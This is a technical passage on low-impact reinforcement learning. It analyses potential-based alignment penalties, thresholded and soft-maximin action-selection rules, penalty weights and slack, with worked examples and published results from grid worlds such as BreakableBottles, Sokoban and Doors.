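Leaving out Φ(s₀) would bring the table back to 240 rows but also change the agent's instructions. With a threshold of 0 and two bottles already on the floor, the agent would start 2 below the threshold before it had done anything. Because alignment comes first in the ordering, the agent would prioritise clearing up other people's bottles over its own delivery, if it could pick them up. That may suit a cleaning robot, but a delivery robot could spend its time tidying things people had put down on purpose.

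### Discounting and the time step

With a discount factor below 1, the plain change in potential no longer determines the agent's accumulated return. The robot that opened a door and later closed it has a return of −0.271, while one that never touched the door has 0, even though both may now be in the same place with the door closed.

Discounted totals are also hard to store. A fixed penalty that may or may not apply at each of ten steps gives 11 possible totals without discounting. With γ = 0.9, each step has a different weight, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations give different totals.

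Vamplew and colleagues point out that even the accumulated return is not enough in this case, because an agent may reach the same environment state with the same accumulated return after different numbers of steps. The later it arrives, the less its future rewards count towards the whole episode's return, so the best action may change. They therefore add the time step to the augmented state, because without it the agent may never settle on a stable policy. They believe they are the first to identify this as necessary in multi-objective Q-learning, although an earlier paper had included the time step for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Since the number of steps may have no limit, they suggest storing γ^t instead, which lies between 0 and 1.

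The full shaping form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), removes one of these two additions. Its discounted sum after t steps is γ^tΦ(s_t) − Φ(s₀), so the agent can calculate its accumulated return from the state and the time. With Φ(s₀) = 0, the total to compare with the threshold becomes

$$V_A = \gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_t) + Q_A(s_t,a)\big]$$

The factor γ^t can reverse a decision. Suppose the term in brackets is −5 for a route that breaks a vase, and the threshold is −2. With γ = 0.9, the total is −2.15 at step 8, so the robot rejects the route, but −1.94 at step 9, so it accepts. The room and the damage are the same at both steps, so the table must include the time step to represent both decisions. For BreakableBottles with a limit of 100 steps, that again means up to 24,000 rows.

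A threshold of 0 is an exception. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change whether a total is below 0 or which of two negative totals is larger, so the time step doesn't matter and the environment state is enough.

A designer with a negative threshold could omit γ^t and compare the term in brackets directly. The table would return to 240 rows, and the robot would reject the vase route at step 9 as well. But the limit would then apply to damage as discounted from the present moment. Damage expected 20 steps from now would be discounted enough to pass the threshold but would fail it once it was 5 steps away, so the robot might set out on a route and turn back halfway.

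The simplest solution is to set γ = 1 for the alignment objective, which is reasonable when every episode is sure to end. The state-only table therefore works best for tasks with a clear end, such as a delivery.

### Rewards after deployment

An agent with one ordinary reward needs that reward only while it learns. Once its policy is fixed, it can act on the observed state alone. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent that uses augmented states must keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, because its state includes the sum of its rewards so far.

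An agent can easily track its accumulated return in a video game or in online trading, because the rewards are still available after training. It is harder for robots such as those Vamplew and Foale cite, which learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids. These robots acted on what their cameras showed, but measuring their rewards took extra equipment such as thermal cameras, motion capture sensors and accelerometers. A robot that needs its accumulated return would have to take this equipment out of the laboratory, which a robot with a single reward need not do, and would lose track of its total if the equipment failed. Training in simulation causes a similar difficulty when the reward depends on internal variables of the simulator that nobody can measure in the real world.

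Vamplew and Foale suggest training a reward model, which predicts the reward for each move from one state to another, and using its predictions after deployment. This can go wrong when rewards are partly random. In their fairness example, the model would learn that the opening move gives an average reward of (2, 2), although it always gives (4, 0) or (0, 4). After deployment, the agent would have an accumulated return of (2, 2), which never occurred in training, and would choose wrongly half the time. If another opening move always led to (3, 3), an agent that can't observe its rewards should choose that move, for a utility of 3 instead of 2. They therefore recommend using the reward model during training too, if the designer knows that the true rewards won't be available after deployment.

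They don't discuss potentials, but the derivation above suggests that an agent doesn't need an alignment reward after deployment if the potential is computed from the state. With γ = 1, a fixed starting state and no cap on the task reward, the preferred action depends only on the environment state, so the designer can store the action for each state when training ends. For BreakableBottles this would be a list of 240 actions, and the deployed agent would need neither the rewards nor the potential.

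The problem caused by random rewards in the fairness example can't arise here. The alignment reward is a fixed function of the states before and after a step, so a reward model with enough data could in principle learn it exactly.

This inference holds only if the deployed agent can observe everything that the potential measures. If motion capture sensors tracked every object during training and the robot later has only its own camera, it may not detect that a vase broke in a room it has left. The designer then no longer needs a reward signal but still needs the sensors. In practice, the same equipment may measure both the reward and the potential.

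A potential would still make the robot less vulnerable to temporary faults. If a sensor fails for ten steps, a robot that adds up per-step penalties misses any from those steps, and its total stays wrong for the rest of the episode. A robot that calculates Φ(s_t) has the correct total again as soon as the sensor recovers. Small measurement errors can also accumulate when penalties are added up. An error of 0.1 at every step could add up to 10 over 100 steps, but an error of 0.1 in the current potential puts the total off by only 0.1.

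The conditions that enlarge the table also determine what the robot must keep track of after deployment. It needs a clock if the threshold is negative and the full discounted shaping form is used. If the starting state varies, it needs a record of how it found the room, such as photographs. If the designer penalises locking people in, the robot must also detect each incident as it happens, because the state of the room afterwards won't show it.

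## Tests in grid worlds

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested the alignment reward in four small worlds: UnbreakableBottles, BreakableBottles, Sokoban and Doors. They graded the agents by a hidden performance score, R*, which equals the task return minus a deduction for the condition the agent leaves the world in. The details below come from *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2022), in which Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas reran the tests with other ways of choosing actions.

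### Four worlds and a hidden score

In both bottle worlds, the agent has to deliver two bottles along a row of five cells. It can carry both at once, but then each of the three middle cells brings a 10% chance of dropping one. In UnbreakableBottles the agent can pick up a dropped bottle, but in BreakableBottles the bottle breaks. Sokoban is a version of the box test by Leike and colleagues, with larger deductions.

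| World | Task reward, besides −1 per step | Potential is −1 when | Deduction in R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bottle worlds | 25 per bottle delivered | a bottle is on the floor | 50 per bottle left there |
| Sokoban | 50 at the goal | the box has left its original cell | 25 per wall touching the box |
| Doors | 50 at the goal | any door is open | 10 per door left open |

An agent that learned only from the task reward would take the quickest route in each world. We can calculate that route's score and compare it with the score of the route the designer wants.

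| World | Quickest route | R* | Preferred route | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnbreakableBottles | carry both bottles | 43.7 | the same | 43.7 |
| BreakableBottles | carry both bottles | about 28 | carry one at a time | 36 |
| Sokoban | push the box into a corner | −4 | push the box aside, then back | 40 |
| Doors | leave two doors open | 25 | close them | 43 |

Carrying both bottles takes 6 steps and gives a return of 44. In the unbreakable version, the agent drops a bottle 0.3 times per delivery on average and needs one extra step each time to pick it up. In the breakable version, it has a 27% chance of breaking one, in which case it receives the deduction of 50 and has to fetch a replacement. Carrying one bottle at a time takes 14 steps but breaks nothing.

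In Sokoban and Doors, the last move evidently earns the 50 without the usual −1, so the eight-move path through the doors scores 43 and the ten-move corridor scores 41. On the box layout of Leike and colleagues, cornering the box takes five moves and scores 46 − 50 = −4. Pushing it aside, walking round it and pushing it back takes eleven moves and scores 40. Both totals match the published results.

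The size of the deductions is arbitrary. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, point out that one unit of alignment counts as much as 10 to 50 units of task reward, depending on the world. More importantly, the potential in each world measures nearly the same thing that R* penalises. The tests can therefore show whether an agent learns to respect a well-chosen potential, but not what happens when the designer leaves something out of it.

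### The 2021 agents

The agents used Q(λ), a variant of Q-learning in which each new reward also updates the value estimates for earlier steps, the most recent ones most strongly. To explore, they ranked the available actions by how many others each one beat, then chose at random, favouring higher-ranked actions more strongly as training went on. This exploration method suits thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO), which ranks actions without giving them a single score.

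The main version of TLO caps only the alignment value. Another version tries to bring both objectives up to their thresholds before maximising either. Smith and colleagues treated the main version as the best rule from 2021 and used it as their benchmark.

In the 2021 experiments, agents using thresholded rules could reportedly learn policies that balanced the two objectives. During learning, however, they sometimes stopped doing anything useful when every way of finishing the task looked too risky.

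### A smooth alternative to the threshold

Smith and colleagues wanted a rule without a fixed threshold, partly because a designer may not know where to put one. Their most successful rule was split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA). It passes each objective's value x through the function

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

and adds the results. A loss of 1 lowers the total by 1.72, while a gain of 1 raises it by 0.69 and a gain of 46 by only 3.85. Large losses on either objective therefore dominate, but every improvement still counts for something.

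Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran for 100 test episodes without learning. The researchers repeated every condition 100 times. The table gives the average R* for TLO, SFELLA and an equally weighted sum of the two objectives.

| World | During learning: TLO | SFELLA | Sum | After learning: TLO | SFELLA | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.81 | 6.54 | 1.48 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
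| UnbreakableBottles | 27.09 | 27.99 | 28.76 | 43.63 | 43.64 | 43.70 |
| Doors | 3.87 | 4.38 | −0.47 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −10.29 | −14.97 | 40.00 | 4.36 | −4.00 |

After learning, TLO scored at or close to the best value in all four worlds. The plain sum scored about the same as an agent with no alignment reward would, because a penalty of 1 is too small to change the route. A larger weight on the penalty would have helped, as the rescaled tests below confirm for Doors. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert note that earlier work on low-impact agents had typically combined objectives linearly, as the plain sum does.

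SFELLA did better than TLO during learning in three worlds. All three differences are statistically significant, but only the one in BreakableBottles is large. There, the task return of some TLO agents stopped improving around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up with SFELLA's until around episode 4,000. In UnbreakableBottles, where carrying both bottles is the right policy anyway, the plain sum did slightly better than either.

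Scores during learning matter if an agent has to train in the real world, because the bottles it breaks while learning stay broken. If the agent can train in a simulator, a good final policy matters more than a fast start. SFELLA's final policy matched TLO's in three worlds and failed in the fourth, although SFELLA is described in the 2022 paper's abstract as reaching "the same optimal performance after learning".

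### Why SFELLA corners the box

Smith and colleagues suggest that getting alignment right before maximising the task reward may be especially important in Sokoban.

SFELLA gives a higher utility to putting the box back than to cornering it, so an agent that knew both routes would put the box back. That route has a task return of 40 and an alignment total of 0, for a utility of 3.71. Cornering the box has a task return of 46 and an alignment total of −1, for a utility of 3.85 − 1.72 = 2.13.

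That route is hard to find because the potential is −1 whenever the box is out of place, whether or not it is in a corner. An agent that pushes the box aside and leaves it there gets the same penalty as one that corners it, and takes two more moves. The agent gets no reward for the first half of the better route until it has learned the second half. Until then, its choice is between cornering the box and not reaching the goal, which earns nothing. If cornering has a positive utility, the agent will probably settle on it.

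We can test this explanation against the runs with rescaled rewards.

| Rule and scale | Utility of cornering | Utility of putting the box back | R* after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, original rewards | 45 | 40 | −4.00 |
| Sum, alignment × 10 | 36 | 40 | −4.00 |
| Sum, alignment × 100 | −54 | 40 | 40.00 |
| SFELLA, original rewards | 2.13 | 3.71 | 4.36 |
| SFELLA, task × 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.61 | 32.52 |
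| SFELLA, task × 0.01 | −1.34 | 0.34 | 40.00 |

The agents put the box back reliably only when cornering it was worse than earning nothing. When the two outcomes were almost exactly equal, most runs succeeded. The other scales in the published results fit the same pattern. The ELA rule also fits. It applies 1 − e^{−x} to gains as well as losses, so no task reward can be worth more than 1, which is too little to offset a penalty of 1.72. ELA averaged 5.28 during learning, compared with −10.29 for SFELLA.

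This is an inference from final scores, and recordings of the agents' routes would test it better. If it is right, TLO succeeds in Sokoban because it avoids the corner before it has found another way to the goal, so it keeps exploring. This early avoidance probably also explains some of the time it loses in BreakableBottles.

### Rewards a hundred times larger or smaller

Smith and colleagues repeated every test with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. They expected SFELLA to perform better than TLO when the scale of the alignment reward changed, since TLO depends on a threshold tuned to one scale.

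Rescaling the task reward made almost no difference to TLO. In Doors, its average during learning stayed between 3.85 and 4.09 at all four scales, and its final score stayed at 43. As in the vase example, TLO's choice doesn't depend on the size of the task reward. The agent using the plain sum closed the doors when the task reward was a tenth or a hundredth of its original size and left them open at the larger scales.

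Shrinking the alignment reward did make TLO fail. At a tenth of the original scale, the penalty for an open door is 0.1, which the threshold evidently allows, and the TLO agents left the doors open for a final score of 25. SFELLA still closed the doors at that scale and scored 43, but at a hundredth of the original scale it left them open too.

According to the published table, SFELLA did significantly better than TLO during learning in six of the 16 combinations of world and alignment scale (five in the paper's text) and significantly worse in two. In the 16 combinations with rescaled task rewards, it did better in ten and worse in five. Smith and colleagues concluded that robustness to rescaling was not SFELLA's main advantage after all. They suggested that SFELLA is more useful where a designer wants unusually large rewards or penalties to change the agent's behaviour, which TLO largely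 prevents.

They also tested whether SFELLA learned faster because it is smooth, by rounding the alignment values before applying the function. SFELLA's average in BreakableBottles was 6.61 with rounding to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 with rounding to the nearest whole number, and 1.39 with rounding to the nearest 100. The last result is weak evidence about smoothness, because rounding to the nearest 100 turns every alignment value in this world into 0, which removes the alignment objective. The fall to 4.08 is better evidence, but rounding to the nearest whole number also removes some information, since it turns the expected loss of 0.27 from carrying two bottles into 0.

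### Applying the function to each reward

In the experiments above, SFELLA acts on Q-values when the agent chooses an action. In their 2021 paper, Smith and colleagues also tried applying it to each reward as it arrived. SFELLA then lost its advantage in BreakableBottles and did much worse than TLO in Doors.

They had expected no long-run difference between the two methods. That is reasonable for one reward received repeatedly, but an episode adds up many different rewards. Opening a door gives an alignment reward of −1, which becomes −1.72, and closing it gives +1, which becomes 0.69. The agent therefore has a net loss of 1.03 even after returning the door to its original condition. The transformed rewards no longer telescope, so the reward for closing a door is too small to make closing it worthwhile. A designer who wants to penalise large changes disproportionately should build this into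 the potential itself, for example by squaring the distance, because the changes in any potential still cancel.

### The squared-error rule

Squared error based alignment (SEBA) leaves the task value unchanged and replaces the alignment value x with −x². It did no better than the plain sum at the original scale. Smith and colleagues explain that SEBA requires alignment values that are never positive, such as the negative of the number of current violations. The change in potential does not meet this requirement, because closing an open door can have a Q-value of +1. SEBA turns this into −1, which penalises the repair.

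The obvious correction is to square the total for the whole episode, Φ(s) + Q_A, instead of Q_A alone. With correct estimates this total is never above 0, so squaring it would not make a repair count as damage.

The scores suggest that scale mattered at least as much as the sign. A single open door or displaced box has a value of −1, and −(−1)² is also −1, so SEBA at the original scale gives it the same penalty as the plain sum. SEBA and the plain sum had almost identical scores during learning, at −0.48 and −0.47 in Doors and −14.98 and −14.97 in Sokoban. When the researchers multiplied the alignment reward by 10, the penalty for a single violation under SEBA rose to 100, and the agents reached the best final score in both worlds. In Doors, an agent can only reach that score by closing the doors behind it, so positive rewards for closing them didn't prevent the right behaviour.

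### Two descriptions of the bottle reward

Smith and colleagues describe the alignment reward for the bottle worlds in two ways. When describing the environments, they say it is −1 when a bottle is on the ground and 0 otherwise, which reads like a per-step penalty. But when discussing SEBA, they say the environments compute it as a "potential difference".

The results show that the agents received the change in potential rather than a per-step penalty. In BreakableBottles, TLO refused to carry two bottles, so it must have rejected an expected alignment loss of 0.27. Under a per-step penalty, carrying two bottles in UnbreakableBottles would give an expected alignment loss of at least 0.3, since every dropped bottle spends at least one step on the floor. With the same threshold, TLO would have rejected that too and carried one bottle at a time, for a score of 36, but it scored 43.63. With the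 change in potential, picking the bottle up cancels the loss, so carrying both is acceptable. The figures of −1 and 0 in the description are therefore the values of the potential.

MO-Gymnasium, whose bottle environment Klassert originally contributed, also calls the environment's third reward a "potential-based penalty" for bottles left on the ground, and lists its range as −1 to 0. That range fits a change in potential when bottles are breakable, because the number on the floor never falls. When they are unbreakable, picking one up should give a reward of +1, which is outside the listed range, so anyone using that option should check which rewards the agent receives.

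### Did the agents need to remember past rewards?

Smith and colleagues built a version of their algorithm that adds the accumulated return for each objective to the state. They cite the 2021 work to support the claim that learning can fail to converge without this information. However, they used the version without it for the four worlds, apparently because adding it didn't improve the results, though their sentence on this is awkwardly worded.

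The theory predicts this for TLO because the discount factor is 1, every episode starts in the same state, and the alignment reward is a change in potential.

The Doors result also supports the narrower point that the agent must consider past losses when it compares actions, even if its table doesn't store them. A TLO agent that compared Q_A alone would take the corridor and score 41. The agents averaged 43.00, so they apparently took past rewards into account.

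The remark is weak evidence for conditioning on the state alone, though, because Smith and colleagues mention it among their settings and don't present it as an experiment. A test of the theory would compare a change in potential with a per-step penalty, each with and without the accumulated return. Only the per-step penalty should benefit from the extra information.

Even that comparison might show little in these worlds, because the threshold was so close to 0. TLO accepted a loss of 0.1 in Doors and rejected one of 0.27 in BreakableBottles. If the threshold was the same in both, a single lasting violation was enough to exceed it. An agent with a per-step penalty would then need to track only whether it had already failed, not by how much. A world where the designer allows, say, three broken bottles out of ten would be a harder test.

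The theory doesn't predict that SFELLA can choose the best action from the state alone. The logarithm makes each further unit of task reward worth less, so the best action can depend on how much the agent has already earned or lost, and the state doesn't include the number of steps taken. SFELLA still succeeded in three worlds without the extra information, probably because one action was usually clearly better than the others.

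### Larger environments

Smith and colleagues regard tests in simple grid worlds as a necessary first step towards complex domains. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a comparative study that cites the 2021 proposal, also uses discrete environments.

A table of Q-values would soon become impractical in larger environments. MO-Gymnasium lets the user lengthen the row of cells in the bottle task, and each additional middle cell may or may not have a bottle on the floor. A row of n cells has n × 3 × 2 × 2^{n−2} states, which is 240 for five cells, 15,360 for ten and about 31 million for twenty. The table still grows with the environment even when a potential removes the need to record the agent's history. Beyond a certain size, the agent needs a neural network to estimate Q-values for states it has never visited, and errors in those estimates could greatly affect a rule with a sharp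 threshold.

The state of these worlds also lists every bottle and door. A robot with a camera would have to infer the potential from images, and a mistake about a door would directly cause an error in the alignment reward.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test bed, the game of growing and dying cells in which Turner and colleagues later tried attainable utility preservation. It concluded that impact measures of the time needed further research before they could be applied to environments with large, changing state spaces. The cell-count penalty in those later tests most closely resembles the 2021 potential, since it also measures distance from the starting state, and it worked badly where new cells kept appearing at random. Using the same distance as a potential would stop the agent from being penalised repeatedly for old changes, but it would still lose reward for every cell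 that appeared by itself.

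## Adding the penalty to a single reward

Algorithms for environments too large for a table, such as PPO, usually expect one reward per step. A designer can still use the change in distance from the starting state with them, by multiplying it by a weight w and subtracting it from the task reward:

$$r(s,s') = r_P(s,s') - w\,\big[d(s',s_0) - d(s,s_0)\big]$$

Griffin and colleagues study "distance-impact penalties", which are rewards based on a state distance. They describe these penalties as scalable and immediately compatible with model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without a model of the environment.

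Their central theorem, that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, follows from the telescoping sum when γ = 1. The return for a whole episode is

$$G = G_P - w\,d(s_T,s_0)$$

where G_P is the task return. An agent that maximises G therefore has no reason to avoid a change that it will undo before the end, except for the effort involved.

An agent that uses a weighted sum doesn't need to store past penalties of any kind, so a potential no longer has the advantage of a smaller Q-table. It still has an advantage in Doors, where the agent can open a door and close it again with no net penalty.

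Griffin and colleagues report that the penalties prevented side effects in their grid-world experiments while still letting agents complete their tasks. Whether a penalty does both depends on the weight it is given in the reward.

### How large the weight has to be

An agent chooses a harmful shortcut if the extra task return exceeds the penalty. To deter it, the designer needs

$$w > \frac{\text{task return gained by the shortcut}}{\text{extra distance in the final state}}$$

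In Doors, leaving the doors open saves two moves, each with a reward of -1, and adds 1 to the final distance, so the penalty's weight must exceed 2 for closing the doors to give the higher return.

This figure depends on how the distance counts open doors. The 2021 potential is −1 whether one door or both are open. If the distance were the number of open doors, the penalty for leaving both open would be 2w, and any weight above 1 would be enough.

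A designer who doesn't know the layout can use a weight large enough for the worst case. Suppose each episode stops after 100 moves. The task return then lies between −100 and 50, so no shortcut can gain more than 150. Since the smallest possible damage adds 1 to the distance, a weight above 150 makes the agent prioritise the condition of the doors in any layout. But the agent would then rather run out of time than leave open a door it couldn't close, just as it would if alignment came first with a threshold of 0.

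A weight large enough to make the best policy avoid the side effect may still be too small for an agent that is learning. In Sokoban, putting the box back is the better policy at any weight above 6, but the agents that Smith and colleagues trained still cornered the box at a weight of 10. Cornering the box is better than earning nothing unless the weight exceeds 46.

Too large a weight can also make learning harder. *SafeLife 1.0* tried several weights on tasks in which agents created or removed patterns of cells. A penalty during training almost always lowered task performance, and no single weight was clearly best. In one task that was already difficult without a penalty, even mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit and did not make it any safer.

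*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, published by the experiment-tracking software company Weights & Biases, describes a similar sweep of penalty weights. Agents had to fill marked squares with living cells, with existing patterns in the way. They could achieve moderately high reward or low side effects, but not both. At every weight tried, they had a worse combined score than an agent that did nothing.

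A perfect learner trained on the combined score would do at least as well as doing nothing, since that is one of its options. So the result doesn't show that every weight is bad. The agents may have learned poorly, or the penalty used in training may have differed from the one in the final score.

### Discounting

With γ below 1, the full shaping form still charges for the final distance alone, but the total penalty shrinks as the episode gets longer:

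$$\gamma^T w\,d(s_T,s_0)$$

At γ = 0.99, the factor γ^T is about 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.007 after 500.

Discounting shrinks late task rewards as well as the late penalty, so the penalty weakens only relative to earlier rewards. If the agent earns its whole task reward on the last step, discounting shrinks the reward and the penalty by nearly the same factor. The penalty becomes too weak when the agent benefits early from the damage and is penalised only at the end.

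Suppose a robot gets a reward of 2 for breaking something, which adds 1 to the distance, and the episode ends 100 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the penalty outweighs the reward only if its weight exceeds 2/0.99^100, or about 5.5. If the episode ends 500 steps later, the weight must exceed about 304. With the plain change in distance, the robot is penalised at the same step as it is rewarded, so a weight above 2 is enough in both cases.

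The difference is small in a short episode. The six-move route through Doors now has a discounted task return 2.84 higher than the eight-move route, partly because the agent reaches the goal sooner. The penalty for leaving the doors open is 0.94w, so the weight w must be just over 3 instead of just over 2.

The full shaping form can also stop a robot from finishing. Suppose the task reward is 50 for reaching the goal and 0 for each move, and the robot has already broken something with a weighted distance of 60. Finishing on the next step would add 50 − 0.99 × 60 = −9.4 to its total, discounted from that step. If it never finishes, the discounted penalty approaches 0, so waiting forever is better. The robot also receives a shaping reward of 0.6 for each step it stands still. Subtracting 1 per move would remove this incentive, because waiting forever would then subtract 100 from the total.

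The plain change in distance avoids this problem. Because of discounting, undoing a side effect doesn't fully cancel the earlier penalty, but this matters less with a weight than with a threshold of 0. With w = 4 and γ = 0.99, a robot that closes a door three steps after opening it loses 0.12 in discounted return, which is small compared with what it would lose by taking a long detour.

### When the penalty is wrong

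A designer will rarely get the distance exactly right. Griffin and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient conditions under which a misspecified distance leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and they give error bounds for when it doesn't. We can derive similar results from the formula for G when γ = 1 and episodes are sure to end.

Let P(s) be the penalty the designer should have attached to a final state s, and P̃(s) the one actually used. If P̃ − P is the same in every state where an episode can end, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal. Mistakes about other states don't change which policies are optimal. For example, the distance may be far too large when a vase is in the robot's gripper, provided that no episode can end with the vase there. Such a mistake could still slow learning, because the robot would at first avoid picking the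 vase up.

This condition is also necessary if the optimal policies have to stay the same for every possible task reward. Suppose a robot can end in state x or state y, and the penalty for y should be 1 higher than the penalty for x but is 3 higher. If the task reward is 2 higher for y, the robot should choose y but will choose x. Whenever the intended and actual gaps differ, some task reward will lead the robot to the wrong choice. For a single known task, the gaps don't always have to match. In Doors, for example, every weight above 2 gives the same policy.

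If the condition fails, the size of the mistake limits the loss. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the correct penalty, π* the best policy under that penalty, and π̃ the best policy under the penalty actually used. With e(s) = P̃(s) − P(s),

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi) \le \max_s e(s) - \min_s e(s)$$

where s ranges over the possible final states. The reason is that π̃ does at least as well as π* under the wrong penalty, so any advantage of π* under the correct one must come from the difference in their expected errors.

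For example, suppose the correct weight in Doors is 3 but the designer uses 1.5. The error is 0 with the doors closed and −1.5 with a door open, so the agent can lose at most 1.5. It leaves the doors open and scores 45 − 3 = 42 under the correct weight, which is 1 less than the 43 it could have scored.

The bound is less useful when the designer forgets a feature. If breaking a vase deserves a penalty of 15 and the distance ignores vases, the bound is 15. A robot that breaks the vase to gain 0.9 then loses 14.1, close to the bound. The bound also grows with the weight w, which multiplies any error in the distance, so raising w to deter damage increases the loss that such errors can cause.

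### A price, a limit or a slack

A weight determines how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid damage. If w = 5 and each move reduces the reward by 1, the agent will take up to five extra moves to avoid one unit of damage. A threshold instead limits the damage, much like the limited "budget" of impact suggested by Amodei and colleagues. Choosing a weight requires the designer to compare damage with task reward, while choosing a threshold only requires knowing how much damage, measured by the distance, is acceptable.

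The same difference affects how much an agent interferes with other people's changes. With a weight of 5, the agent would take fewer than five moves to remove a change of size 1, whereas with a threshold of 0 it could take any number.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, put the limit on the task instead. They call this limit the slack, and it is the most expected task return that the agent may give up to reduce side effects. With a slack of δ, the agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected side-effect penalty among those that satisfy

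$$V_P^{\pi} \ge V_P^{*} - \delta$$

Here V_P^π is the expected task return of policy π, and V_P* is the highest possible. The definition bounds the loss, whereas a weighted sum needs tuning and may give no guarantee about the task.

They use the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. If avoiding the rug took ten times as long, the owner might prefer some dirt. We can compare the three rules by giving this robot three routes:

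- over the rug, with 10 moves and damage of 4
- along its edge, with 13 moves and damage of 1
- through another room, with 100 moves and no damage

We then block the edge, and finally replace the rug with a valuable one, for which the damage is 40.

| Rule | All routes open | Edge blocked | Edge blocked, valuable rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 5 | edge | over the rug | other room |
| Damage of at most 1, then fewest moves | edge | other room | other room |
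| Slack of 5 moves, then least damage | edge | over the rug | over the rug |

The weight is the only one of these rules that takes into account both the size of the damage and the length of the detour, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on either. The threshold protects even the cheap rug, though this takes the robot 90 extra moves. The slack limits the robot to 15 moves but lets it ruin the valuable rug.

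A slack is therefore a poor choice when damage could be severe. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. A slack may be easier to choose than a weight for these side effects, because an owner can say how much delay is acceptable without deciding how many extra moves a clean rug is worth.

Their agent also starts without knowing what counts as a side effect. It has a reliable model of its task and learns a penalty from people's feedback or its own exploration. The feedback may include penalty signals, approval of actions, corrections or demonstrations. The agent generalises from these examples to other situations and plans again with the learned penalty. The method also estimates the smallest slack that would let the agent avoid the side effects.

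This depends on the agent's description of the environment containing the relevant details. If the state doesn't record where the rug is, the agent can't learn to avoid it. Biased feedback can also mislead the agent. If every route crosses the rug, no amount of slack will help, so a proposed second method has a person make small changes to the environment, such as moving the rug.

A slack is harder to apply one action at a time. With γ = 1, the total expected loss is the sum of what the agent gives up at each decision by not taking the best action. If the slack is 5 and there are at most 100 moves, an agent that never gives up more than 0.05 per decision is sure to stay within the slack. But it would also reject a single detour that gives up 3, even though the total slack allows it.

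The agent could instead track its remaining slack by subtracting each loss. After losing 3 on a detour, it would have 2 left for the rest of the episode. The alignment reward could still be a change in potential, and the agent wouldn't need to remember past damage because this rule doesn't cap damage. But two robots in identical rooms could have different amounts of slack left, so the environment state alone would no longer determine the best action.

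## Thresholds, chance and errors in the learned values

An agent with a threshold on damage relies on estimates of the damage each action will cause, so a small error near the threshold can change which action it chooses. In 2021, *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* identified this as a previously unreported interaction between noisy Q-values and non-linear rules for choosing actions.

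A weighted sum limits the harm from such errors. If an error of 0.1 in one action's score makes the agent choose wrongly, it loses at most 0.1. With a threshold, the loss can be far larger than the error. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions worth (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). The utility is the second number, minus 100 if the first number doesn't exceed the threshold. (The paper prints the threshold as 0.88, but the example only works if it is between 8.5 and 9, so 8.8 is probably the intended value.) An agent that overestimates the 8.5 as 9 chooses the second action, expecting a utility of 6, and gets −94 instead of the 5 it would have got from the first action.

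### Stuck with two bottles

In BreakableBottles, setting out with two bottles has a true Q_A of −0.271, because the agent has a 10% chance of a breakage in each of the three middle cells. We assume a threshold of −0.2, which would fit the published results. With this threshold and correct Q_A values, the agent delivers one bottle at a time.

Now suppose the agent makes some trips with two bottles while exploring. Treating each trip as one update with a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate could change like this:

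| Trip with two bottles | Estimated Q_A afterwards | Acceptable at −0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| (correct value at the start) | −0.271 | no |
| No breakage | −0.244 | no |
| No breakage | −0.220 | no |
| No breakage | −0.198 | yes |
| One breakage | −0.278 | no |

Three safe trips in a row have a probability of 39%, so this is an ordinary run of luck. More experience doesn't remove the problem if the learning rate stays constant. For an outcome of size 1 with probability p, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of

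$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,p(1-p)}$$

Here that is 0.10, which is more than the distance of 0.071 between the true value and the threshold.

The agent can also get stuck when its values are correct. Suppose it picks up a second bottle while exploring. Its only actions are left, right and pick up, so it can't put the bottle down. Going right is too risky. If it tries to go left past the end of the row or pick up a third bottle, it stays where it is and incurs no alignment loss. It therefore remains at the source and loses 1 unit of task reward per step, because no amount of task reward can compensate for an unacceptable risk.

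Eventually an exploratory move takes the agent to the right. If it doesn't drop a bottle in the first middle cell, the remaining risk is 0.19, which is barely acceptable, so it carries on. But a single breakage from that cell would lower the estimate to −0.271, and the next time the agent would turn back to the source.

The agent learns to avoid this trap. While it stands still, the task value of having picked up the second bottle keeps falling. When it next holds one bottle, setting off and picking up another bottle have the same alignment value, so it chooses by task value and sets off. It also explores less as training goes on and picks up fewer second bottles by accident. This would explain why some TLO agents stalled partway through training in the published tests, though the curves don't show where the agents were standing.

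Pessimistic errors tend to last longer than optimistic ones. An agent that underestimates the risk of an action takes it and soon gets evidence against its estimate. If it overestimates the risk, it avoids the action, so only exploration can correct the mistake.

Once every action is below the threshold, even tiny errors can affect the agent's choice, because the cap no longer creates ties. Suppose a visitor has broken a vase and two routes have the same true total of −5. If the agent estimates them at −5.01 and −5.00, it takes the second, even if that route is 90 moves longer. It would help if the agent treated two values as equal when they differ by less than a small slack. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* describes a method of this kind by Skalse and colleagues, but the method requires very small slacks, which may be smaller than the noise in the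 estimates.

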